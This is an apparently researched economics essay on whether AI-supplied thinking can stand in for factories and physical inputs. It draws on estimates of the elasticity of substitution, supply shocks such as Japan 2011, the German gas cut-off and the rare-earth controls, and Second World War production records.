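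Charles Jones worked out a version of this theory six years before his weak-link model. In *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005), he derives how output depends on inputs when firms can choose among all the techniques discovered so far. The result depends on how the quality of techniques varies. If it follows a Pareto distribution, the long-run σ between capital and labour is exactly 1, even if σ within each technique is close to zero. A Pareto distribution has a long tail. However good a technique is, the same fraction of the techniques that match or beat it are at least twice as good.

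The derivation is short if each technique uses its inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose a technique can make at most aM units from M machine-days and at most bR units from R kilograms of material, and that a and b vary independently from one technique to another. The chance that it can make more than y units is the chance that a exceeds y/M, multiplied by the chance that b exceeds y/R. With Pareto tails, this is proportional to M^α R^β / y^(α+β), where higher values of α and β mean that very good techniques are rarer. The best of N techniques then makes about

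Y = (constant × N × M^α × R^β)^(1/(α+β))

This formula has σ = 1, so extra machines raise output even if the material is fixed. Output also rises with N, the number of techniques, when both physical inputs are fixed. If N grows in proportion to the AI cognition used for research, σ between that cognition and physical capital is also 1, and output has no ceiling. But output grows much more slowly than N. With α and β both at 2.5, a hundred times as many techniques multiplies output by only 2.5.

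The result depends on a tail that never ends, which would mean that some technique could make a drone from a gram of material. If a product must contain some minimum amount of material, output again has a ceiling, although it may be far above present output. *A New Class of Production Functions* (Growiec, 2006) shows that σ also need not be exactly 1, because the long-run formula can be a CES function with a different σ when the two qualities of a technique depend on each other. For example, if the designs that save machine time also tend to save material, every plant will choose the same few designs, and there will be little scope for trading one input against the other.

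Some evidence suggests that countries choose techniques to suit the inputs they have. *The World Technology Frontier* (Caselli and Coleman, 2000; published in the American Economic Review in 2006) estimated how efficiently countries used capital, skilled labour and unskilled labour in the 1980s. Countries with plenty of skilled workers used skilled labour and capital efficiently but unskilled labour relatively inefficiently. Caselli and Coleman explain this with a menu of "blueprints" from which firms pick whichever suits their country's inputs, which makes a shortage less harmful. They also found that poor countries tend to be unable to use the best blueprints. AI might remove that barrier where it consists of missing know-how. However, Caselli and Coleman inferred these efficiencies from output, inputs and wages, and the estimates describe long-standing differences between countries, so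 they are weak evidence of how fast a country can change technique.

In practice, producers may have few techniques to choose from. In a presentation on technology and development, Verhoogen (2022) credits economists of the 1970s with the insights that an industry typically has only a few techniques, each using inputs in roughly fixed proportions, and that better products usually require newer techniques that use more capital. A country that hopes to make up for missing factories with fewer but smarter drones may therefore need more equipment to make each one.

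### What thinking cannot hurry

Amodei does not expect intelligence to overcome every shortage at once. He proposes that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He compares an AI-rich world to an air force with plenty of pilots but no planes. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The first includes the time it takes to build and test things, though he does not list factories separately.

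Amodei thinks that, over time, intelligence "routes around" most of these limits, though never the laws of physics. AI might devise laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or help to build a larger particle accelerator when physicists lack data. This matches Jones's theory, in which substitution is low at first and increases later. But a particle accelerator is a huge piece of physical capital, so solving the data shortage this way requires more construction. Amodei says the key question is how fast all this happens and in what order, and he does not try to answer it for manufacturing.

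One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that such bottlenecks have no workaround. That is reasonable as a claim about what is eventually possible, but a country short of shells this year needs a specific workaround that already works.

Suppose a new casting process takes 24 months to bring into use, with ten months for design, eight for making the tools and six for trials. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, the design would take three days, but the tools and trials would still take 14 months. AI could shorten the trials by simulating some and running others side by side, except where each trial depends on the result of the last. Toolmaking would be harder to speed up in a country with few factories, because it probably has few toolmakers too, and they may already be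 busy keeping the old process going.

Even once the new process is running, the gain may be smaller than expected. In the plant that has only the time-saving design, a further design that halved machine time again but still used 8 kg of material would leave output at 125.

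## Statistical estimates of how far inputs replace each other

In theory σ could take almost any value, so economists have tried to measure it from how firms respond to prices. They have published thousands of estimates for labour and capital, but far fewer for skilled workers, software or computing power.

### From prices to σ

A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible chooses its mix of machines and workers so that the last dollar spent on either adds the same output. With a CES formula, this implies

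ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is capital, L is labour, w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and drone workshops respond by using 5 per cent more machinery per worker, σ is about 0.5. Economists can also work from shares of spending, since a dearer input takes a larger share only if σ is below 1.

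The trouble is that technology changes while prices do. If new tools let each worker do twice as much, and σ is below 1, a workshop will want more machines per worker even if wages and machine costs stay the same. An economist who overlooked the tools could mistake this for a response to prices. Once we allow for technology, the equation in growth rates becomes

growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × (growth of labour's productivity − growth of capital's productivity)

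where productivity means how much effective work an hour of labour or of machine time supplies.

Every estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, depends on some assumption about technology. *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in the American private sector from 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 per cent a year and wages grew by 0.9 per cent a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology favoured neither input, σ would be 1.9. But a σ of 0.5 fits equally well if labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, and so does a σ of 1.5 if capital's grew 0.7 points a year faster. More data of the same kind would not help, because economists proved in the late 1970s that prices, inputs and output cannot determine both σ and the direction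 of technical change.

For neither input to have become less productive, σ would have to be above 1.38. At 0.5, the productivity of capital must have fallen by 0.9 per cent a year. The capital depletion that Jones and Tonetti describe, with machines spread over more tasks, could explain such a fall. Young finds signs of this depletion across 61 industries, where the measured productivities of capital and labour trade off against each other. A low σ would also be compatible with progress in both inputs if official statistics missed much of the growth. At 0.5, though, true productivity growth since 2004 would have to be 1.2 per cent a year instead of the official 0.3, which Young considers implausible.

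The problem remains in data on individual firms. Demirer (2025), in *Production Function Estimation with Factor-Augmenting Technology*, studied manufacturers in the United States and four developing countries and found that economists who ignore technology that favours labour overestimate how much capital contributes to output.

### Capital and labour

Young's own solution is to assume that shocks to the productivity of capital, labour and purchased inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption heroic and later relaxes it to see how much his other results change. His best-fitting models put σ between capital and labour at about 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti quote 0.4 to 0.5 from an earlier draft. The case for a σ below 1 is weaker than these estimates make it appear. In a simplified version that holds each input's share of income at its average, a σ of 0.59 and a σ of 1.42 fit the data equally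 well, and only the shares' movement over time favours the lower value.

The same data provide little evidence about how well a producer can replace purchased inputs, such as materials and energy. Young's best-fitting model has a low σ between these inputs and the combination of capital and labour, but the second-best model has a high one.

Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated σ for a single plant by comparing American factories in high-wage and low-wage areas. These wage differences last long enough for plants to adapt to them. Oberfield and Raval then added the effect of customers switching between plants. When wages rise, goods from plants that use a lot of labour become more expensive and lose sales to goods from plants with more machines. The σ for manufacturing as a whole, which combines both effects, is 0.5 to 0.7 according to Jones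 and Tonetti. An army that needs a particular shell cannot switch to a product that takes less machinery to make, so the lower figure for a single plant may be the better guide to a military shortage.

The best-known estimate of σ above 1, about 1.25, comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014). Labour's share of income has fallen in many countries since the early 1980s, and they found that it fell further where the price of investment goods fell faster. Cheaper machines reduce labour's share only if σ is above 1. The comparison covers decades, so it could capture changes of technique that don't show up in Young's annual data. But if the countries where machine prices fell faster also automated faster for other reasons, the estimate is too high.

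Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Three-quarters are below 1, and the average is about 0.9. They also found evidence of publication bias, because imprecise studies report higher values than precise ones. Without it, the two would have the same average. The bias probably arises because few people publish an estimate that is negative, which theory rules out, or too small to distinguish from zero. Extrapolating to a perfectly precise study reduces the average to about 0.5, the figure that Young quotes. Jones and Tonetti quote 0.3, which also corrects for two choices of method that tend to raise estimates. One of these is the use of comparisons between countries, which counts against Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate.

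A narrower survey by Knoblach and colleagues (2020) covers 2,419 estimates for the United States. According to Young, the mean estimate of σ between capital and labour for the whole economy is 0.54, and values between 0.45 and 0.87 are plausible after corrections for method. In the equal-weights formula, a hundredfold increase in intelligence with fixed physical capital would multiply output by 1.8 at the bottom of this range and by 6.8 at the top. The evidence that σ is below 1 is fairly good, but the size of the gains from AI would still be very uncertain even if AI behaved exactly like labour.

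### Skilled workers, software and computers

Labour includes manual and mental work. Krusell and colleagues (2000) separated the two roughly by education, counting workers with a college degree as skilled. They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) at about 0.67 between equipment and skilled workers and about 1.67 between equipment and unskilled workers. Equipment therefore tends to replace people without degrees and make the work of people with degrees more valuable.

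*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) updates this model and estimates a σ of 0.24 between equipment and skilled workers. Allowing two standard errors either way for sampling error gives a range of 0.23 to 0.25. The gap between 0.24 and 0.67 is a better guide to the real uncertainty, since both figures come from versions of the same model.

Of the older statistics, these estimates come closest to measuring how well thought can replace machines, and the gap between them has large consequences. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's formula, skilled workers account for 68 per cent of the income of skilled labour and equipment together. If the number of skilled workers grew without limit while equipment stayed fixed, the combined output of the two would rise by 43 per cent at a σ of 0.24. With the same weights, it would rise nearly tenfold at a σ of 0.67. However, a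 degree is a crude measure of knowledge because it does not distinguish a machine designer from a lawyer. A skilled worker's pay also covers work that AI cannot do without a body.

Luduvice and Pinheiro also treat AI as a separate kind of capital. They estimate that σ between AI and the combination of skilled workers and equipment is 0.89, with a range of about 0.84 to 0.96 given the uncertainty in their assumed rates of return and profit. Although that is close to 1, AI accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the income of the group formed by all three inputs, which leaves little room for gains from adding more AI. Starting from average conditions in their data, a hundredfold increase in AI capital would raise the group's output by 9 per cent, and an unlimited increase would raise it by 23 per cent.

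They measure AI by investment in computers and peripherals because there is no long enough series on AI chips. This counts the machines AI runs on, not the mental work it does, and better software can get far more of that work from the same machine. Their formula also assumes a σ of 1 between buildings and everything else, so it cannot be used to test whether a shortage of factory buildings would cap output.

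Another way to measure knowledge is by how much firms have invested in it. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, groups information and communication technology with intellectual property, which in national accounts consists largely of research and software. Across a panel of European countries, he finds that this group is a gross substitute for labour, whereas traditional capital is a gross complement. If AI resembles the assets in this group, it may replace workers without removing the need for ordinary buildings and machines. His result for the group seems to conflict with Jones and Tonetti's argument that computers' falling share of American income is a sign of low σ. Jerbashian's inclusion of research and software may explain part of the difference.

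Changes in accounting can affect such results. Until 1999, American statisticians counted spending on intellectual property as a running cost, not an investment. Young cites research showing that this practice explains the apparent stability of labour's share of income in earlier American data.

### Computing power and researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, come closer to comparing thought with equipment as inputs. Their two inputs are AI companies' staff and the computing power those staff use for research. Computing power comes from chips in data centres, so it is a form of physical capital. They use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

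The result matters for The Economist's exception, the leap to a superintelligence that improves itself. If σ is above 1, AI systems that do research could keep accelerating their own progress with a fixed stock of chips, as long as discoveries do not get harder too quickly. If σ is below 1, this can happen only if each discovery makes the next one easier. But then human researchers could set off the same acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

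They estimate σ in two ways. The baseline measures the computing input as raw computing power and gives 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. The alternative measures it as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

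The same history can support both estimates. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by using 380 times as much of it per researcher, as a σ of 2.58 implies. The company now spends 38 times as much on computing for each dollar of pay, which looks like strong substitution. But suppose the largest models have also grown, and testing an idea at full size takes 380 times as much computing as before. The company can then run the same number of full-size experiments per researcher as it used to, but each costs 38 times as much relative to pay. The ratio of experiments to researchers hasn't changed despite the steep rise in price, so σ measured this way is zero.

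Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with raw computing power | σ with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of computing costs | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
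| Local wages used to correct for feedback | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The researchers describe the results as "qualitatively similar" throughout, but the baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is less robust than that suggests. Calculating computing costs differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. With data from 2020 onwards it is 1.49, but the margin of error includes values well below 1.

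The baseline also fails a test that Whitfill and Wu propose. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of the companies' models should not change the estimate, yet doing so moves it from 2.58 to about zero. But the data for the alternative are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments depends on this ratio, so the assumption makes that number the same for every company in every year. The data therefore cannot show whether companies ran fewer experiments as the cost rose, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The staff numbers are also rough because they include people who do no research.

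The two results differ in what they treat as the physical requirement. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, they can achieve a lot with cheap computing, but if only full-size experiments are informative, the computing they need grows with the size of the models. Whitfill and Wu allow for learning from small experiments, but they assume that people and AI are equally good at it. An AI that learned more from small experiments would need less computing for each discovery, just as a redesigned motor needs less time on the winding machine.

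### How far the estimates carry over to AI and factories

The more relevant these estimates are to AI and factories, the less reliable they are. The capital–labour figures, one of which Kording and Marinescu use, rest on the most data but mix physical and mental work. The estimates for skilled workers separate out some of the mental work but differ by a factor of nearly three. Whitfill and Wu examine the most relevant pair of inputs, but they have the weakest data and study research rather than production. Together, the estimates make a σ below 1 the better guess for a country that keeps to existing techniques, but they don't show whether the value is nearer 0.3 or 0.9.

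People who model AI therefore often assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets σ between computing power and scientists at 1 for its main results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a σ below 1 between research tasks and leaves the computing needed for experiments to later work. In the model of a Latin American economy in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026), cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers if it substitutes for them and increases their employment if it complements them. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026), better AI raises wages unless σ between labour and AI is implausibly high, but the evidence on what is plausible comes largely from robots and earlier automation.

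Even an accurate estimate might not hold for the lopsided mix of inputs that AI would bring. In the 34 years that Young studied, American capital per unit of labour rose by less than 80 per cent. No firm in these data could buy expert thought for almost nothing, so we cannot learn from them how firms would use it.

An estimate of σ could be too high or too low. If the drone workshop's winding machine stands idle for a fifth of the day, better scheduling can raise output by up to 25 per cent. An economist who saw only the first half of that improvement would conclude that thought replaces machines quite well. Once the machine runs all day, further scheduling adds nothing, and σ drops to zero. But if the workshop has a thousand times as much engineering as any firm in the data, it may find a motor that needs no winding machine, and then even the highest estimate of σ would be too low.

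## What firms did when a physical input suddenly ran short

A sudden shortage gives a cleaner measure of σ than ordinary price data, because technology has little time to change. When an earthquake destroys a parts factory, its customers' plants lose a physical input, but their engineers know as much as they did before. Whatever those plants still produce must come from using the remaining inputs differently.

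Suppose the drone workshop buys its motors from abroad, and one month only half of them arrive. If σ is zero, the workshop makes half as many drones. If σ is higher, its people and machines make up some of the loss, perhaps by repairing faulty motors they would normally scrap. The test works only if the workshop keeps its other inputs in place. If it sends half its staff home and idles half its machines, output halves whatever σ is.

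### Japanese parts in 2011

The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 provided a nearly clean test of how firms respond when a physical input suddenly runs short. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points in a month and did not return to trend until July, largely because damaged power stations caused long blackouts. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2015; published in a journal in 2019) used customs and census records on individual firms to trace the effects in the United States. It concentrated on the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which bought nearly 22 per cent of their inputs from Japan, compared with 1 per cent for other firms.

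These subsidiaries' imports of parts and materials were lowest in June and returned to trend in October. Their output fell immediately, by about the same percentage as their imports, which implies a σ close to zero. The firms did not significantly change their workforces, so this case passes the test that other inputs stayed in place.

Boehm and colleagues also fitted a production function to each firm's figures for the six months before and after the disaster. For the Japanese subsidiaries, they found a σ of 0.03 between materials and the combination of labour and capital. The people and machines already at the plants, engineers included, could make up for almost none of the missing parts. Between Japanese materials and materials from elsewhere, σ was 0.2 for these subsidiaries and 0.42 to 0.62 for firms without a Japanese parent.

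This difference probably arises because Japanese subsidiaries import mainly from their own corporate groups, and a part made for one company's engine is hard to find elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, found the same pattern across many natural disasters. When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers lost a lot of output, especially if the supplier made inputs they could not easily get from anyone else. The customers' other suppliers suffered too, since a carmaker without gearboxes also stops buying seats. In a VoxEU summary, Barrot and Sauvagnat say they would expect similar results inside a single firm when a disaster hits the division that makes a particular part.

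The main weakness of the earthquake study is its measure of output. No monthly production figures exist for these firms, so Boehm and colleagues used the firms' exports to Canada and Mexico, assuming that each firm exports a fixed share of its output. If firms short of parts served their American customers first, exports would exaggerate the fall in output, and the true σ would be somewhat higher. But total American manufacturing output also fell by about one percentage point, so the production losses were real.

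### Germany without Russian gas

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued over whether to stop importing Russian gas, which supplied more than half of the country's gas. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, asked whether Germany wanted to "destroy our entire economy". Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast that stopping imports would cut output by 6 to 12 per cent, while a group of academic economists forecast a fall of 1 to 3 per cent. Germany kept buying, but Russia sharply cut the flow through its main pipeline in June and stopped it at the end of August.

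Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compared these forecasts with what happened. German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Nobody can observe what Germany would have produced with Russian gas, and Moll and colleagues are judging their own side's forecast. But if the cut-off had reduced output by 12 per cent, the economy would otherwise have grown by around 12 per cent, which is implausible.

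Their explanation is that a very small σ has very different effects from a σ of exactly zero. Their CES formula gives gas a weight of 1 per cent, about its share of German spending before the crisis. If the gas supply falls by 20 per cent, output falls by 20 per cent at σ = 0, but by only 2.7 per cent at σ = 0.05 and 0.2 per cent at σ = 1. Because gas is a small part of the economy, diverting a little of everything else towards saving it can prevent most of the loss.

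This result does not carry over to factories, because physical capital has a much larger share of costs. With a weight of one half, as in the earlier example, a 20 per cent shortage at σ = 0.05 reduces output by 17 per cent, close to the 20 per cent loss at σ = 0. The size of the shortage also matters. Russia's cut removed gas equal to 41 per cent of previous German consumption. If Germany had found no other supplies and drawn nothing from storage, the same formula with a 1 per cent weight on gas gives a loss of 25 per cent at σ = 0.05 and 8 per cent at σ = 0.1. The critics therefore had reason to worry, but they underestimated how much gas Germany could get elsewhere.

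Germany replaced most of the missing gas with imports from other countries, above all Norway. Liquefied gas, which travels by ship, also helped. Germany had no terminal to unload it at first, so most of it came through existing terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France. Germany hurried to build its own, but the first opened only in mid-December. The new terminals supplied just 3 per cent of previous consumption that winter and were far less useful than the spare capacity in neighbouring countries.

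Gas consumption still had to fall by about 20 per cent, and industry cut its use by 26 per cent. Some of industry's cut came from changing how goods were made. One glassmaker switched its melting furnaces from gas to fuel oil, which is probably impossible overnight but feasible with a few months' notice. Another large part came from importing goods that take a lot of gas to make. BASF drastically cut ammonia production in Ludwigshafen and made more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper. About 300 products account for 90 per cent of German industry's gas use, and most are widely traded.

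Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and metals fell by nearly 20 per cent, so these industries did not find a way to maintain production with much less gas. Output in the rest of German industry, which buys their products, barely fell. Imports prevented the chain of shortages many people had feared, in which a lack of glass would lead to a lack of bottles and then of medicines. The small economic damage from the gas cut-off is therefore stronger evidence that trade can make up for a missing input than that ingenuity can. The ammonia BASF imported was also made in factories, and a country under blockade could not have bought it.

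In his *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), the economist Tarek Hassan agrees that the low forecast was right, but stresses that the outcome depended on good policy. Germany compensated households and firms according to how much gas they had used in the past, so they still saved the full market price on every unit they did without. A price cap would have weakened that incentive. Mild weather also helped, but Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13 per cent of the gas saved in 2022 to it.

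### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, catalysts, lasers and many other products. In 2009 China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and in September, during a dispute over a fishing boat, it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. By 2011 prices had risen 10- to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China abandoned the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

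New mines and processing plants were slow to relieve the shortage. The Australian company Lynas had approval for a processing plant in Malaysia in 2007, but the plant did not start production until 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work only in 2018. Some firms had stockpiles but would not sell them because they feared running out themselves.

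Users began to redesign their products much sooner. Toyota, Honda, General Motors, Hitachi and others announced efforts as early as 2010 to make products with less of the metals or none. About a year after prices peaked, the Korean firm Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor that works without a rare-earth magnet, and gave the price rise as the reason in its application. Some uses were harder to change, such as the lasers that boost signals in fibre-optic cables, where no other element could replace erbium.

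Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, tested whether such examples were part of a general change in what firms invented. They ranked industries by how much rare earth they need and how hard those metals are to replace. They used a language model to pick out patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. They found no clear increase in China, where the metals remained plentiful.

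Exposed industries outside China also exported more. Each additional standard deviation of exposure added 0.35 percentage points a year to export growth between 2010 and 2018, or about 3 per cent over the period. Alfaro and colleagues think the scarcity prompted enough invention to make these industries more competitive. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes more expensive takes up a larger share of costs, so finding ways to use less of it becomes more profitable. A low σ in the short run therefore encourages the research that later makes the shortage less harmful. In their model, the restrictions considerably harm other countries if technology stays fixed, but almost all of the loss disappears once technology can adapt.

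The evidence on patents is stronger than the evidence on exports. Many of the exposed industries make parts for electric cars and wind turbines, which were growing quickly anyway. Alfaro and colleagues control for demand and subsidies, and the result holds in a comparison with the same industries in China, but the effect on exports is indistinguishable from zero for American industries alone. A patent doesn't show that a factory used the idea. The near-complete recovery is a result of the model, so it is less certain than the findings on patents and exports.

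### The magnet controls of 2025

China's threat to withhold rare earths worked a second time in 2025, which suggests that invention had not freed manufacturers from Chinese supplies. In April China restricted exports of seven rare earths and of the magnets made from them, and brief stoppages on American production lines were enough to make Trump back down over tariffs. In October it announced wider controls, which IFP (2025), an American think tank, describes as covering every country in the world. They apply even to some products made outside China, and to the tools, technical information and help from Chinese nationals that other countries need to make their own. The Economist reports that some controls remained in December 2026 and that American robot start-ups still struggled to do without Chinese magnets.

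One reason the threat still worked is that the surge in patents faded after 2015, when the metals became easy to buy again. Firms that had learned to use less had little reason to keep paying for new research or for heavier motors. An electric-car motor with ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, weighs about 30 per cent more. The other reason is that new capacity came slowly, and more in mining than in processing. China's share of mining has fallen to about 60 per cent, but it still does about 90 per cent of the processing that turns ore into usable metal. Better designs reduced how much rare earth users needed, but they still depended on Chinese plants for most of what they used.

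China's decision to restrict technical information suggests that know-how is part of what other countries lack. The metals are hard to separate because they are chemically very similar. An AI that understood the process well could help a newcomer avoid years of mistakes, but the newcomer would still need a separation plant, permission to handle radioactive waste and a steady supply of ore.

### Weeks, months and years

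Across these cases, production was almost completely rigid for the first weeks or months, somewhat flexible within a year and much more flexible over several years. But the inputs also differed. The earthquake cut off specialised parts, while gas is the same whoever sells it, so the better result in Germany need not be due to the longer time. Comparisons within each case are more informative. The type of input matters even when time does not differ, because in 2011 all the firms had the same few months to respond, and those with a Japanese parent, which relied more on parts from their own groups, had a much lower σ. Time matters too, because after 2010 users of the same input went from paying almost any price for it to designing some products without it as the years passed.

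Engineering knowledge helped most where a product could work in another way, as with the position sensor, or where existing equipment could take another input, as with the glass furnaces. AI could probably shorten this stage by finding such options faster or preparing them before a crisis. It would have helped the American plants less in 2011. Their output recovered along with their imports as factories in Japan restarted, and there is no sign that the plants had learned to do without the parts.

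Those short of gas terminals or rare-earth processing plants had to use somebody else's or wait for new ones. Germany could use its neighbours' terminals because the terminals had spare capacity and the neighbours were willing to help. Buyers of rare earths had no comparable alternative to China, so they had to wait years for new plants.

A factory uses up parts, gas and metals, so losing them reduces output at once. Machines last for years, so a country that can no longer import machine tools can keep its existing factories running for some time. The shortage appears first in the new factories it cannot equip. The country would have longer to look for substitutes than the firms that ran out of parts in 2011. China's controls on the tools for making magnets, for example, do little to a magnet plant that already has its equipment but can delay new plants.

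## Production records from the Second World War

In the Second World War, the American government ordered far more arms than factories could make, whereas the firms that lost their parts, gas or magnets were short of supplies. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 military aircraft, which leading economists thought was beyond the country's capacity. The industry made about twice that number in 1944 alone. The war lasted long enough for factories to change their methods and add plant, so their records give some idea of how much each contributed to output.

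### The learning curve and the Liberty ship

The usual explanation for such gains is the learning curve, the fall in cost or labour per unit as the total number of units ever made rises. Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane falls as a power of the number already made:

cost of the Nth aircraft = cost of the first × N^(−b)

If b is 0.32, roughly the average for American ships, aircraft and trucks in the war, each doubling of total output cuts the cost of each unit by 20 per cent. The hundredth aircraft then costs 23 per cent as much as the first.

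The most famous example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years (Thompson 1999, draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). The first took 244 days from keel laying to delivery, but by 1943 a typical ship took about 40. Labour per ship fell from more than a million hours to about half a million.

Much of the time saved came from welding and prefabrication. Welding took less labour than riveting and was faster to teach. With prefabrication, workers built large sections of the ship elsewhere in the yard, then lifted them by crane onto the berth from which the ship would be launched. The first Liberty ship occupied its berth for 150 days. At that rate one berth can launch two or three ships a year, but at 30 days a ship it can launch twelve. Better organisation therefore made up for missing berths, though it required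 cranes, welding sets and a lot of flat ground for assembly.

Early studies of Liberty ship production had poor data on the yards' equipment, so they credited experience with gains that partly came from investment. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) corrected this with the yards' investment records from the National Archives. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the new data, and later researchers read his results as showing that most of the rise in output per worker came from added capital. Thompson also found that some of the gain came at the expense of quality. Welded hulls could crack, especially in cold water, and a few Liberty ships broke in two.

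The yards seem to have retained what they learned. Other economists had estimated that shipyards forgot quickly, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero. Because wartime workers changed jobs often, much of the knowledge was probably in layouts, tools and procedures, which other yards could copy more easily than a craftsman's skill.

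### Experience or the passage of time

Even without new equipment, a factory's costs may fall for reasons unrelated to its own experience, such as better methods spreading from other industries. Economists usually struggle to separate the effect of experience from that of outside improvements. When production grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of cumulative output rises in nearly a straight line over time, so either could explain the fall in costs. Low costs can also cause high production, because cheaper products attract more buyers.

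Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used wartime production records to avoid both problems. Battlefield needs largely determined orders, and production surged and then fell. At Ford, for example, output of one armoured car reached 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. The low cost therefore did not come only from running the line at high volume.

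An earlier version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used 152 monthly series on labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle, along with unit costs for more than 500 military products and price indices for ten broad categories. In both versions, experience and a time trend common to all products each accounted, on average, for about half of the fall in costs.

Suppose one country has made twice as many drones as its rival. On a learning curve with an exponent b of 0.32, its next drone takes 20 per cent less labour than its rival's. If only half of that exponent reflects experience, the advantage is about 10 per cent. The smaller advantage still lends some support to Zhang's view that factories are a source of knowledge.

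"Experience" here covers anything that grows with a product's total output, including research and new machines. Lafond and colleagues do not try to separate these, so the equal split does not mean that thought caused half of the gain. The time trend could include new equipment too. The effect of experience also varied by product, from a steep fall in costs to almost no change.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

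The best historical evidence that ingenuity can replace missing capacity is in *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2024). Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, studied the monthly reports that American aircraft plants had to send to the army's air force. His 2023 working paper covers 61 plants making 83 models. He measures output in aircraft rather than dollars, and capital mainly by the floor space in use.

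Between January 1942 and the wartime peak, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold, while the number of aircraft grew 3.5-fold. Output per unit of input therefore rose by about 40 per cent, and added labour and plant account for most of the growth in numbers. But the aircraft also got bigger. Ilzetzki estimates that productivity measured by weight rose by roughly 250 per cent, which would make it at least as important as the added inputs. Weight probably exaggerates the gain, because a bomber twice as heavy does not usually take twice the work.

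Ilzetzki finds that the government sent more orders to plants that were already getting better, so these totals do not show whether pressure caused plants to improve. He therefore predicts each plant's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. When military strategy required more bombers, for example, a bomber plant got more orders for reasons that had little to do with its own efficiency. Using this method, he finds that a 10 per cent rise in orders raised output per hour by about 3 per cent within a year.

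Ilzetzki compares plants that were already busy early in the war with less busy ones. His main measure is the hours worked at a plant as a share of what they would have been if every shift, day and night, had been as full as the first one on Monday. He also uses weekly hours per worker, local wages and the government's list of areas short of labour. By the main measure, when orders rose, output per hour grew about 60 per cent more in the busier plants than in the others. Total factor productivity, which also allows for floor space, grew by roughly 4 per cent in the busier plants for a 10 per cent rise in orders, compared with 2 per cent in the others.

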